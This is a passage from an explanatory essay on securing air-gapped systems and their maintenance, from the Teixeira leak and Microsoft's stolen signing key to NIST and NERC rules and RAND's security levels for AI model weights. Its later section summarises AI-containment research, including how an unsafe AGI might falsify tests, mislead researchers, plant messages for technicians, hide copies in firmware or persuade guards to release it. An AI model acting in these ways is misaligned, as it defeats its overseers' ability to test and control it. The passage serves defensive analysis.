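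- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on top-secret sites. Nobody wrote it down.
- On September 15, a colleague saw him copying from an intelligence product onto a sticky note. He was told to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had destroyed it.
- On October 25, he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with information he should not have had. He claimed that it was also available from open sources. His superiors doubted this and ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
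- On January 30, 2023, a colleague caught him viewing intelligence again.

Security officials heard nothing until after the fourth incident, and then they received a heavily watered-down account without the written memos. The inspector general found that three people who understood their duty to report had intentionally failed to do so. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". Others were confused by inconsistent rules about whether to tell a supervisor or a security official. Supervisors also had a reason to write only an informal memo, because formal discipline for members on federal duty required coordination with a squadron in Maryland.

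Supervision was even weaker at night. When there was no intelligence mission, Teixeira's three-person crew was alone in the facility, and its main job was to watch the heating and ventilation and answer the phones. Maintenance tasks could leave one of them alone for hours, and no controls monitored what anyone printed.

The FBI arrested Teixeira on April 13, 2023. He pleaded guilty the following year and received a 15-year prison sentence. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that the Guard disciplined 15 members, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander. The Air Force reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other organisations. The inspector general estimated that proper reporting could have shortened the leak by several months. Such reporting probably would not have prevented the leak, because Teixeira had apparently been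 posting for about five months before the first incident.

Earlier concerns about both Teixeira and Snowden did not reach the people who could have used them. Teixeira's background check had found negative information, but nobody told his unit. The concerns about Snowden came from the CIA, where he had worked before he joined the NSA's contractors. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of an entry in a shared clearance database. The NSA's security office had checked that database in 2009, shortly before the entry appeared. A new background investigation, completed in 2011, found nothing negative, but the investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors. The House committee could not say whether the NSA would have handled his hiring differently if it had known of the entry.

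### A stolen signing key and a missing crash record

In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials using one of Microsoft's cryptographic keys. Microsoft initially said the key had left an isolated network inside debugging data. There is little evidence for this explanation, though it is still widely repeated.

When a user logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data that shows other services that the user has logged in. A signing key marks the token as genuine. Anyone who holds the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

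The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to break into email accounts. The board was a US government body that investigated major computer security incidents. The hackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023, and a separate flaw made it work on government and business accounts too.

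Microsoft published its explanation in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* in September 2023. The signing system ran in what the company described as a highly isolated production environment, where staff could not use email or browse the web. In April 2021 the system crashed and produced a crash record. Software should have removed the key from the record but failed, and a later scan missed the key. Staff then moved the record to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Microsoft said this was consistent with its standard process. The hackers later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

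In Microsoft's explanation, the engineer needed crash records to find faults, and one of the records the engineer's account could reach accidentally contained a key that could open mailboxes around the world. No one at Microsoft needed to act dishonestly or even break a rule. Microsoft called this the "most probable mechanism" because it no longer had logs that could show the hackers taking the record.

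The board found no evidence that the key had ever been in a crash record. In November 2023, Microsoft told the board it had realised soon after publishing its account that the account was inaccurate, because it had not found a crash record containing the key. Microsoft did not add a public correction until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board cited this delay as one reason for judging Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

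In its correction, Microsoft kept its leading hypothesis that operational errors had let the key out of the signing environment and that the hackers had then reached it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account. It also softened its description of the old rules, explaining that "consistent with standard debugging process" had meant that nothing prohibited staff from moving crash records out of the signing environment, so it could have happened. The current process prohibits such transfers.

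The break-in to the engineer's account is better established. The engineer came from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the hackers had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued corporate credentials for use on that device. Between April and August 2021 the hackers used this access to enter the corporate network, where they showed particular interest in how Microsoft managed identities and logins. The timing fits the debugging hypothesis, and no other intrusion into Microsoft's network by this group is known, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions.

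Investigators worked through 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. Microsoft found no evidence of a malicious insider. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key had been taken, or whether the hackers had other keys. The case shows that Microsoft's rules in 2021 left a way for debugging data to carry a key out of an isolated network, and that the company took this possibility seriously enough to close the route, but it does not prove that the key was taken this way.

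The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, through an alert rule its security staff had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The rule drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox activity and used a detailed log that came only with a more expensive licence. It had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the day the new alerts appeared.

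### Digital escorts

In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported how Microsoft supervised maintenance workers on the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The arrangement called for someone to watch a worker's every step, which might seem a more direct safeguard than searching logs for anomalies.

The department had citizenship requirements for people handling its sensitive data, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China. About a decade earlier, the company had begun using "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances, to enter commands for foreign engineers who had no direct access to the sensitive systems. According to ProPublica, an engineer might briefly describe a job, such as installing an update, changing a firewall or reviewing logs to find a fault. The escort then copied the engineer's commands and pasted them into the government's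 cloud.

The engineer needed a way to carry out repairs on a defence system but officially had no access to it. In practice, the engineer could have commands run on the system if the escort, who had access, agreed to paste them. The escort often lacked the technical expertise to judge what the commands would do.

An escort with little expertise is still of some use. The engineer cannot browse freely, because the escort enters every command and can refuse a request that obviously has nothing to do with the job. Snowden would have found it much harder to search his colleagues' drives if he had needed someone else to enter each command. But an escort who cannot read a command has to rely on the engineer's description of it, and may approve the command in good faith if that description is false or leaves out a second effect. Such supervision can confirm that the work went through the proper channel,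 but it provides little assurance about the work itself.

ProPublica described systems left vulnerable to spying and sabotage but did not identify a theft carried out through an escort. That is weak evidence that the arrangement worked, because an escort who cannot recognise a harmful command will report an uneventful session whether or not the engineer is honest.

Expertise alone would not have solved the problem either. Snowden's fellow administrator understood the systems but accepted a plausible answer. Teixeira's supervisors knew he was reading things he shouldn't but did not report most of it. The State Department's staff succeeded because they had a record that the hackers could not avoid creating, knew what normal activity looked like, and pursued an ambiguous alert. An escort who gets both the commands and their explanation from the engineer has no such independent basis for suspicion.

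The Pentagon objected mainly to where the engineers were. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". Microsoft's chief communications officer, Frank Shaw, then announced that China-based engineering teams would no longer provide technical assistance for the department's cloud, as Windows Central's *Literally no one seems to know anything about this* reported. Microsoft had repeatedly said it disclosed the arrangement to the government, but the security plan it submitted to the Defense Department did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, according to a copy ProPublica obtained. Microsoft declined to comment to ProPublica on the omissions. In August the Pentagon was investigating the practice and had called for a third-party audit.

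In September 2025 the department banned cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by other foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. The ban removes the engineers who worried officials most, but it does not address the difference in expertise between escorts and engineers in other countries. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts or where its replacement engineers would be based. The company confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in another of its government clouds.

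The required record could supply some of the independent evidence that escorts lacked, but only if someone who understands the commands reads it, which may not happen. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the mailbox log in detail, and that smaller ones would have struggled to do so.

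## Rules for servicing isolated systems, 2008 to 2026

On paper, the US government already required escorts to understand the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology compiles *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which federal agencies choose their computer protections. It requires anyone who supervises maintenance staff who lack the necessary clearance to have the "technical competence" for the job. An escort who pastes in commands without being able to read them doesn't meet that requirement.

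Most rules for servicing isolated systems are sensible and fairly old, and public evidence suggests that they fail mainly when people do not follow them.

### NIST's maintenance controls

An organisation that follows the catalogue approves and monitors every repair, whether it happens on site, over a network or at a supplier's workshop. It also keeps records, which NIST suggests should include the date and time, the work done, who did it, who escorted them and which parts they removed or replaced. Afterwards, staff check that any protection the repair might have affected still works, because a technician who unlocks a port to run a test may forget to lock it again.

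Maintenance tools include laptops, test equipment and diagnostic programs, and NIST warns that they can carry malicious code into a facility, deliberately or not. The owner should approve each tool, inspect it for tampering and missing software updates, and check any disc or drive that comes with it. Before a tool leaves the site, staff have to confirm that it holds none of the organisation's data. Otherwise they have to wipe it, destroy it, keep it on site or get a named official's permission to remove it.

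The rules on who may service a system are strictest for classified systems, which is where defence agencies apply them. Technicians can be required to be US citizens and to hold a clearance that covers the most secret information on the machine. Cleared foreign nationals may work only on classified systems that allied governments own or share. If a technician lacks the right clearance, a cleared and technically qualified employee must stay with them throughout. Before the work starts, staff must also erase the machine's working memory and remove or disconnect its disks.

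The rules for remote servicing require approval, monitoring, strong authentication, a record of the session, and closing the connection at the end. A stricter version also requires the supplier's computer to be about as well protected as the one it services. This addresses infections like the one at Davis-Besse, which began on a consultant's server.

The main rule for storage media is to wipe any that leave the organisation's control, or destroy them if wiping won't work. The catalogue also bans portable drives that have no identifiable owner. Organisations can go further and allow only approved drives, or fit cages over the ports.

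The catalogue is less strict than this suggests, because it leaves many blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as who approves the removal of equipment and how soon a spare part must arrive. Many of the stricter controls are also optional. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, lists the ones that apply to those services in *Maintenance (MA)*. The rule on competent supervisors applies in all three listed classes (B, C and D), but the rule that a remote computer must match the protection of the system it services applies only in Class D. No class includes the control on logging remote maintenance sessions and reviewing the logs for odd behaviour, which is a strange control to leave optional after the Snowden case. Suppliers may still have to do this under the catalogue's general rules on audit logs.

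### Scanning stations, one-way links and the two-person rule

A scanning station is a separate computer that checks a drive for malware before anyone plugs the drive into an isolated system. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide for sites that run industrial machinery, recommends scanning drives before and after each use. If the machine that needs the files can't run a scanner, the guide recommends scanning the drive on another approved device.

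Scanners mostly detect known malware. Conficker had been circulating since 2008, so an up-to-date scanner should have caught it long before operators found it at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in 2016. Stuxnet spread for about a year before anyone reported it, and until then a scanning station would probably have passed an infected drive as clean.

Several of the guide's other measures work even against unknown malware. Organisations should buy and label their own drives and treat all others as untrusted. They should switch off Autorun, which starts a program when someone inserts a drive, and block writing to a drive when the machine only needs to read it. They should also reformat a drive before using it on different equipment.

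When a supplier sends a file, the recipient should check its hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody changed the file on the way, but the file could already have contained malware when the supplier calculated the hash.

MITRE recommends an alert when an unapproved USB device appears on an engineering workstation and a program immediately runs from it. To reduce false alarms, it recommends suppressing alerts during approved vendor support and documented remote-access periods. Staff learn to ignore an alarm that goes off at every service visit, but suppressing it makes it less likely to go off when a contractor brings an infected device to a scheduled visit.

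A one-way link, or data diode, is a connection whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so the receiving end cannot send anything back. What the link protects against depends on its direction. A power plant usually points it outward, so that engineers elsewhere can see the plant's readings but nobody can send a command in. An organisation with secrets may point it inward, so that files can enter but nothing can leave.

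A one-way link from the plant network to the corporate network would have kept Slammer out of the Davis-Besse plant. But it would not have stopped someone from stealing data, and a one-way link inward carries malware as readily as updates. The receiving side also can't confirm to the sender that a file arrived intact or request a missing piece. A package server like the one OpenAI used cannot work across a one-way link, so the owner would have to copy a whole collection of packages inside beforehand.

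The two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. NIST offers it as an optional control for wiping storage media. Both people must be technically qualified, partly to prevent false reports that a disk was wiped, and NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

The two-person rule depends on the second person being independent. Some of Snowden's colleagues gave him their credentials when he asked, and someone with a colleague's login can act as both people. A second person who knows only what the first one tells them is in much the same position as Microsoft's digital escorts.

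### Nuclear plants

An unprotected line into a nuclear operator's network apparently broke no rule in 2003. In 2009 the NRC adopted 10 CFR 73.54, which requires operators to protect against cyberattacks on the computers that support safety, security and emergency response. A line like the consultant's, with a path through to a reactor's safety display, would very likely violate that rule.

NRC guidance from the following year describes a design with several security levels, in which data may flow only outward from the most protected ones. This closes the network route inward, so updates, and therefore malware, come in mainly on drives and technicians' laptops. Under the guidance's separate controls for these portable devices, operators should keep each one as secure as the equipment it serves and should not move it between levels.

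### Power companies

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the power industry's standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and both can enforce them. The first eight mandatory standards on computer security, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, date from January 2008. The CIP standards sort systems into high, medium and low impact by how much their loss or misuse could damage the grid. Most systems are low impact and have fewer requirements.

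A technician's laptop counts as a temporary device if it stays connected for no more than 30 days in a row. Jackson explains in *Transient Cyber Assets, Removable Media and PRC-005* that removable media are a separate category because they hold data but can't run programs. The rules for both began to apply to low-impact sites in 2020.

A slide presentation by Texas RE (2025), the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas, describes how low-impact sites can guard against malicious code. They can put antivirus software on their own laptops or restrict which programs may run. For a contractor's laptop, they can review the contractor's protections, such as how current its antivirus software is. They must also be able to detect malicious code on removable media and deal with it. Texas RE found that low-impact sites had trouble making their plans for temporary devices effective, had limited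 training and didn't understand their own systems well enough. A site with these problems may not learn much from a contractor's description of its antivirus process.

Rules on suppliers' remote access to low-impact sites took much longer. The standard CIP-003-9 has only since April 1, 2026 required these sites to be able to tell when a supplier is connected, cut the supplier off, and detect malicious traffic on the connection. In *The Lighthouse*, a series from the regional body ReliabilityFirst, Folkerth recommends treating contract workers as suppliers unless they have the same background checks, training and company-managed laptops as employees. He also explains that a utility has to give a reason for every kind of traffic it lets through, such as which control-centre machine needs the data, and that naming the protocol isn't enough. FirstEnergy started a similar inventory of its connections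 after Slammer, 23 years before the new rule took effect.

The next version extends detection from suppliers' connections to all traffic in and out of low-impact sites. It also requires these sites to authenticate remote users and protect their login details in transit. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved it over the objections of two members of the public. Tammer Haddad argued that detection without a required response lets attackers stay in a network and move on to others, and Michael Ravnitzky wanted mandatory deadlines for responding.

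FERC answered that utilities already need plans for responding to security incidents, and encouraged NERC to cover response times in future guidance. This reasonably answers the claim that nothing requires a response, but it does not address slow responses, as in the case of Teixeira, whose colleagues first noticed him months before security officials heard anything.

FERC also approved eleven revised standards in March 2026 to let utilities make more use of virtual machines, which AI companies also use for sandboxes. NERC requested the changes in July 2024, and they take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). When rules take almost four years to come into force, they will usually have been written for the previous generation of equipment.

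### Replacing a failed drive

Suppose a storage unit with twelve solid-state drives stands in a room that has no outside connection. One drive fails, the unit stops, and the site's own staff can't restart it. They need a technician from the supplier, who has no security clearance. A site that followed the stricter NIST controls might handle the job like this:

1. An administrator files a repair request. A named official approves it and opens a record of the people and parts involved. The FBI lacked such a record when it investigated the typewriters in Moscow.
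2. Staff take a new drive from a locked store on site. They bought it in advance and inspected it on arrival, so nobody has to accept whatever part can be delivered fastest. Inspection addresses tampering on the way, although a device as well hidden as the Soviet bugs might still get past it.
3. Before the technician comes in, staff switch the unit off, which clears its working memory, and lock the eleven good drives away. An employee who is cleared and understands storage units then stays for the whole visit. The technician cannot read the stored data, and the escort can judge the work, which Microsoft's escorts often could not.
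4. The technician's laptop stays outside. The diagnostic program comes in on a drive that the site owns, after a scanning station has checked the drive and somebody has compared the program's hash with the supplier's. This guards against a contractor who doesn't know that a computer is infected, as was probably the case at the companies Stuxnet reached first.
5. The supplier's engineers ask for the fault log. An employee who knows what the unit stored reads the log and removes anything sensitive before it leaves. If nobody can tell what a file contains, it stays inside. This guards against the kind of leak that Microsoft suspected, but never proved, in the theft of its signing key.
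6. When the technician has gone, staff put the drives back, delete any temporary account, lock the ports and test the alerts. Otherwise, access set up for one afternoon could last for years.
7. Two qualified employees destroy the failed drive and both sign the record. NIST lists solid-state drives among the media that resist wiping, and a dead drive may not respond to a wipe command at all. The supplier therefore can't have it back, and the contract has to allow for that. The second signature guards against a false report of destruction. Nobody checked whether Teixeira had shredded his note.

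These steps would still miss new malware inside the supplier's genuine diagnostic program, because the scanner would not recognise the malware and the hash would match. They also turn a fairly small repair into work for at least four people.

### Evidence from audits and repeat incidents

FERC has audited power companies' compliance with the CIP standards every year since the 2016 fiscal year. *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) concludes that most of the protections FERC staff examined met the mandatory requirements, but that possible violations and security risks remained. Staff reached the same general conclusion in 2024.

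Several of the failures in the 2025 audits involved work that companies had handed to contractors:

- One company hired a contractor to make sure that its firewall rules were current and necessary. The contractor didn't do it, which left unnecessary openings in both directions, and the company followed up late.
- A supplier missed the test of a door-access system that the rules require every two years. The company had no good way of finding this out in time.
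- Another company took no part in analysing a scan of its own weaknesses or in deciding which ones to fix first.
- One had contracted out most of its compliance programme without checking that the contractor carried it out.

In these cases, contractors were maintaining the security measures. FERC holds the company responsible even when a contractor does the work, but this gives little protection if the company doesn't learn of a missed task until the next audit.

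FERC acknowledges that the current standards don't contemplate cloud services, since utilities kept their equipment on their own premises when NERC wrote the first standards. A utility may be unable to confirm background checks on a cloud provider's staff, and the provider is unlikely to let the utility actively test the service for weaknesses. Auditors found that one company used cloud services to control access through doors and another used them to control remote logins, both without a documented agreement on who was responsible for security. Some suppliers had advertised their services as compliant when those services could meet only some of the standards.

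According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, FERC staff also raised the issue of AI tools' access in the 2026 audits, under the standard that covers personnel and training. The summary adds that staff found affiliates and suppliers with combined control over power generation.

Audits are better evidence of whether companies follow the rules than of whether the rules keep attackers out. A fall in break-ins would be stronger evidence that the rules keep attackers out, but operators rarely publish break-ins at isolated sites, so outsiders can't count them reliably.

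Repeat incidents give some further evidence for applying known protections before writing new rules. The Pentagon restricted removable drives in 2008, yet the NSA had still not disabled them for every employee who didn't need them when Snowden was copying documents, and the CIA's development network had no effective control on them in 2016. Both agencies knew of the protection but had not applied it, or had not finished applying it. These incidents are not strong evidence that properly applied rules would work, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat the rules might also avoid detection.

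### Delayed patches and workarounds

Operators object that heavy rules make isolated systems less safe in other ways. If every update needs an approval, a scan and an escort, known flaws stay unpatched for longer, and staff who have to keep the system running will look for quicker ways around the rules.

Decent evidence shows that people work around security rules, including the unpacked cipher keys on the USS *Mount Whitney* and the administrator passwords that the CIA's developers shared. The Pentagon partly lifted its unpopular ban on thumb drives after fifteen months. WaterISAC's *New NIST Guide for OT Environments* (2025), written for water utilities, describes portable drives as useful but still dangerous.

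There is less evidence that security rules delay patches. Davis-Besse's engineers hadn't installed the patch against Slammer because they didn't know it existed, not because they were waiting for approval. None of the three main lessons in FERC's 2025 audit report concerns late patches.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle either. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal rules, reports FERC's estimate that complying with CIP-003-11 and documenting it will cost about $25 million over three years, or roughly $15,000 for each of 1,673 organisations. Skilled staff are probably harder to find than money. NERC gave utilities 36 months to comply, taking into account that they would have to hire and train staff as well as buy and reconfigure equipment.

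Defenders of the rules can reply that isolation gives operators some time to patch. If attackers can exploit a flaw only over a network, the patch for a machine without a network can usually wait until the next planned maintenance. A flaw that works from a USB drive is more urgent, because the next update will arrive on one. Staff can sort patches by the route an attack would take and install the few most urgent ones first.

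Preparation also removes much of the delay. NIST's catalogue has a control for obtaining spare parts or support within a set time of a failure. It also allows temporary credentials, valid once or for a very short period, for outside technicians who have to start work with little or no notice. If equipment can't meet a rule, a formal exception is better than a quiet workaround because managers know about it and can add other protections. FERC (2026) considers oversight and alternative protections fundamental when a utility claims that its system can't meet a CIP requirement.

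This reply is convincing for scans and hash checks, which take minutes. It is weaker for rules that need a second qualified person, especially at a small site or on a thinly staffed night shift like Teixeira's. If nobody qualified is available, the site will either wait for the day shift or get a signature from someone who doesn't understand the job. It makes sense to reserve the two-person rule for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing data or disposing of a disk, and to make routine updates as quick as scanning allows.

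## From confined-AI proposals to security levels for model weights, 1973 to 2024

The rules for servicing isolated systems mostly treat people, and whatever they carry, as the danger. Another line of work began with programs that people run but do not trust. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop such a program from leaking the data it works with. Nearly forty years later, writers on advanced AI took up the same problem for a program that might be more intelligent than the people guarding it. By 2024 AI companies had models worth stealing, and RAND, a US research organisation, asked how to stop thieves from copying them.

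### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, or "service", on private data, for example to calculate tax. The service can harm the customer by producing wrong results or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Leaks are harder to detect because, unlike wrong results, they generally leave the customer no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing them the confinement problem.

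He grouped the ways data could escape into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the service can write data for its owner to read later. Legitimate channels carry information that somebody is supposed to receive, such as the bill. The owner needs a copy of the bill, so the service could encode a little of the customer's data in the amount. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. A service can signal through one by changing how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the effect.

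Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical". He instead allowed it to call programs that were also confined or that the customer trusted. Even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, much as OpenAI had to trust the package server it left open to its sandboxes.

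For the other two kinds of channel, Lampson wanted the customer to control what went in. A customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the owner can turn down the job if the amount is wrong. Controlling a covert channel may require slowing the program down so that its load on the computer reveals nothing, which can take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, limiting how much the channel can carry takes fewer. RAND later recommended the same approach for computers that hold model weights. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

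### Confining an advanced AI

Lampson worried about a service that leaks data to its owner. An advanced AI might find channels that nobody planned and use them to influence people.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considered an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. This closes many channels but has to leave one open, because an AI that exchanges no information with people is useless to them. Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels, in which a customer calculates the bill in advance, doesn't work for this one because there would be little point in building an oracle to give answers that people could already work out. Armstrong and his colleagues found that even this narrow arrangement presented considerable challenges.

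Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem*, proposed a stricter confinement protocol, which he hoped might delay the harmful effects of a superintelligent AI while people benefited from its abilities. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, list its main elements as levels of communication graded by how much information is shared, a set of "safe questions", and a way of talking to the AI that leaves no room for hidden messages. These restrictions protect the operator but make the AI less useful. For example, an AI limited to yes-or-no answers has very little room to mislead anyone, but it can't give an engineer a design. Informal role-playing experiments, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another to release it, suggested that human guards are a weak point.

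Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy were mainly interested in testing. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they argued that careful developers would test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks, before using it, but that the testing might be unsafe. In 2017 they described containment as a way to make such tests possible, not as a long-term solution. They thought an unsafe AGI would probably try to falsify its tests, mislead the researchers, break into computers on the internet, and hide dormant copies of itself in firmware, the software built into a device's hardware.

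An air gap gives only partial protection. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that physical disconnection does not protect the test results, the monitoring systems or the hardware. If they are right about firmware, ordinary repair also becomes riskier, because a server returned to its supplier after a test might carry something out with it.

Babcock and colleagues also worried about people who work near an AGI but have no training in dealing with one, such as a technician who might read a server's screen or logs while fixing it. They recommended studying how an AGI could place messages for such people and warning them about actions with risks that aren't obvious. They noted that an alarm system might even have to withhold details of what set it off. This would protect staff from a message planted in the alert but make the fault harder to diagnose.

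Babcock and colleagues also expected that if containment software didn't work with researchers' usual tools, or was too tedious to configure, someone would eventually disable a crucial protection to get around the problem. They wanted the software's makers to test prototypes with working AI researchers, which seems better than expecting researchers to put up with an awkward system.

Their best evidence concerned ordinary software. In every major sandboxing product they examined, someone had found a critical flaw within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They therefore proposed combining several different barriers so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system. Their account of what an AGI would want was much more speculative. It rested on the theory that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek resources and protect itself,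 which nobody could test on an AGI because none existed. They acknowledged that the theory might be false and suggested treating it as an upper limit on the problem's difficulty.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

By 2024, developers were selling access to their most capable models over the internet rather than keeping them in sealed laboratories, and customers expected the service to be available at all times. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treated this as a constraint on how far companies could isolate a commercial model, and examined how somebody might steal, copy or imitate its weights.

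RAND focused on weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Weights are also easier to protect than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere. RAND covered the theft of such algorithmic insights in a separate report in 2026.

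The 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that the software's maker has not discovered |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Stealing a key on which a login system depends |
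| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching an air-gapped network with a USB drive |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Getting into the building as a maintenance worker |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a supplier that holds sensitive data |
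| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. It also included a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence, and some newer ones, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented considered likely.

RAND discusses maintenance and support under several categories. Under physical access, it warns that any job that gives a worker access to the room is enough, even if the worker isn't servicing the sensitive machine. Its examples include attackers who posed as overnight janitors to bug computers at a Japanese bank's London office, and others who reached the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. RAND also describes how an attacker might disrupt an important service, expecting staff to connect debugging equipment to an isolated system as they rush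 to restore the service.

Isolated networks may also connect to the internet by accident. Many secret and top-secret networks run automatic tests for this, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. It isn't clear whether this figure applies to each network or to all of them together, but it suggests owners should test an air gap regularly instead of assuming it still exists.

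The real-world examples are generally good evidence that an attack is possible, but RAND presents some of them with too much certainty. For example, it says that Agent.btz came from a USB device found in a parking lot at a base in the Middle East, but investigators never identified the first drive.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind an operation. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which should probably stop attackers of that class.

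| Attacker class | Approximate size of the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3 |
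| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | SL5 |

Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates, OC3, because they cost about as much to defend against. An employee usually has far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but already has access. Someone in Snowden's position would fall into this class. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

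RAND then rated each class's chance of carrying out each attack, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribing or persuading an employee scores 1 for the first two classes, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Training a candidate and getting them hired scores 1 for the first three, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The ratings assume the target is an average technology company with SL1 protections, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, whether or not the attacker goes on to steal them.

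### What SL3 requires of staff and suppliers

At the first two levels, companies mostly apply ordinary good practice, such as installing updates promptly and keeping weights on servers instead of laptops. SL3 changes how employees work, because even authorised users may no longer read the weights directly. Under RAND's three alternatives, staff can use software that the security team has certified as hard to misuse for copying the weights, run any code they like on a machine that limits how much data comes out, or work on an isolated network in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

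RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally satisfies none of the three conditions, because it needs full access to the weights. A company that wants to reach SL3 would have to replace these tools or move the people who use them into the isolated room. RAND suggests letting no more than 50 people into such a room and no more than 20 copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve a full copy, such as the one OpenAI presumably made for Los Alamos.

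The limits on output are a version of Lampson's proposal to limit the capacity of covert channels. In RAND's example, a researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years. But a thief could compress the weights first. Four bits per weight can be enough for decent performance, so a trillion weights might take up half a terabyte instead of two. Part of a model may also be useful. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which cuts the 83 years to about eight at most.

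RAND also suggests capping the number of accounts at, for example, 50. If an attacker controlled all of them, the time would fall to two months. An attacker who used all 50 accounts to their limits could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model's size, although RAND suggests in the same passage that the total should stay below 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and a company would need to do its own calculation.

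SL3 also requires any supplier whose staff, software or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself, and RAND includes air conditioning in the supply chain. Guards sweep the premises for intruders about every hour and for unauthorised devices about every month. Employees with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months, and staff learn how to report a colleague's suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, as Teixeira's colleagues did.

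### Isolation and repair at SL4 and SL5

SL4 requires companies to keep the weights on physically separate equipment, with a few defined connections to the outside. The hardware limits total output to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5% a year. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and antennas and block USB ports. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the equipment, and even two people together cannot enter without further approval. The company runs software inside the boundary that constantly tries to reach an outside computer, to check that the isolation still works.

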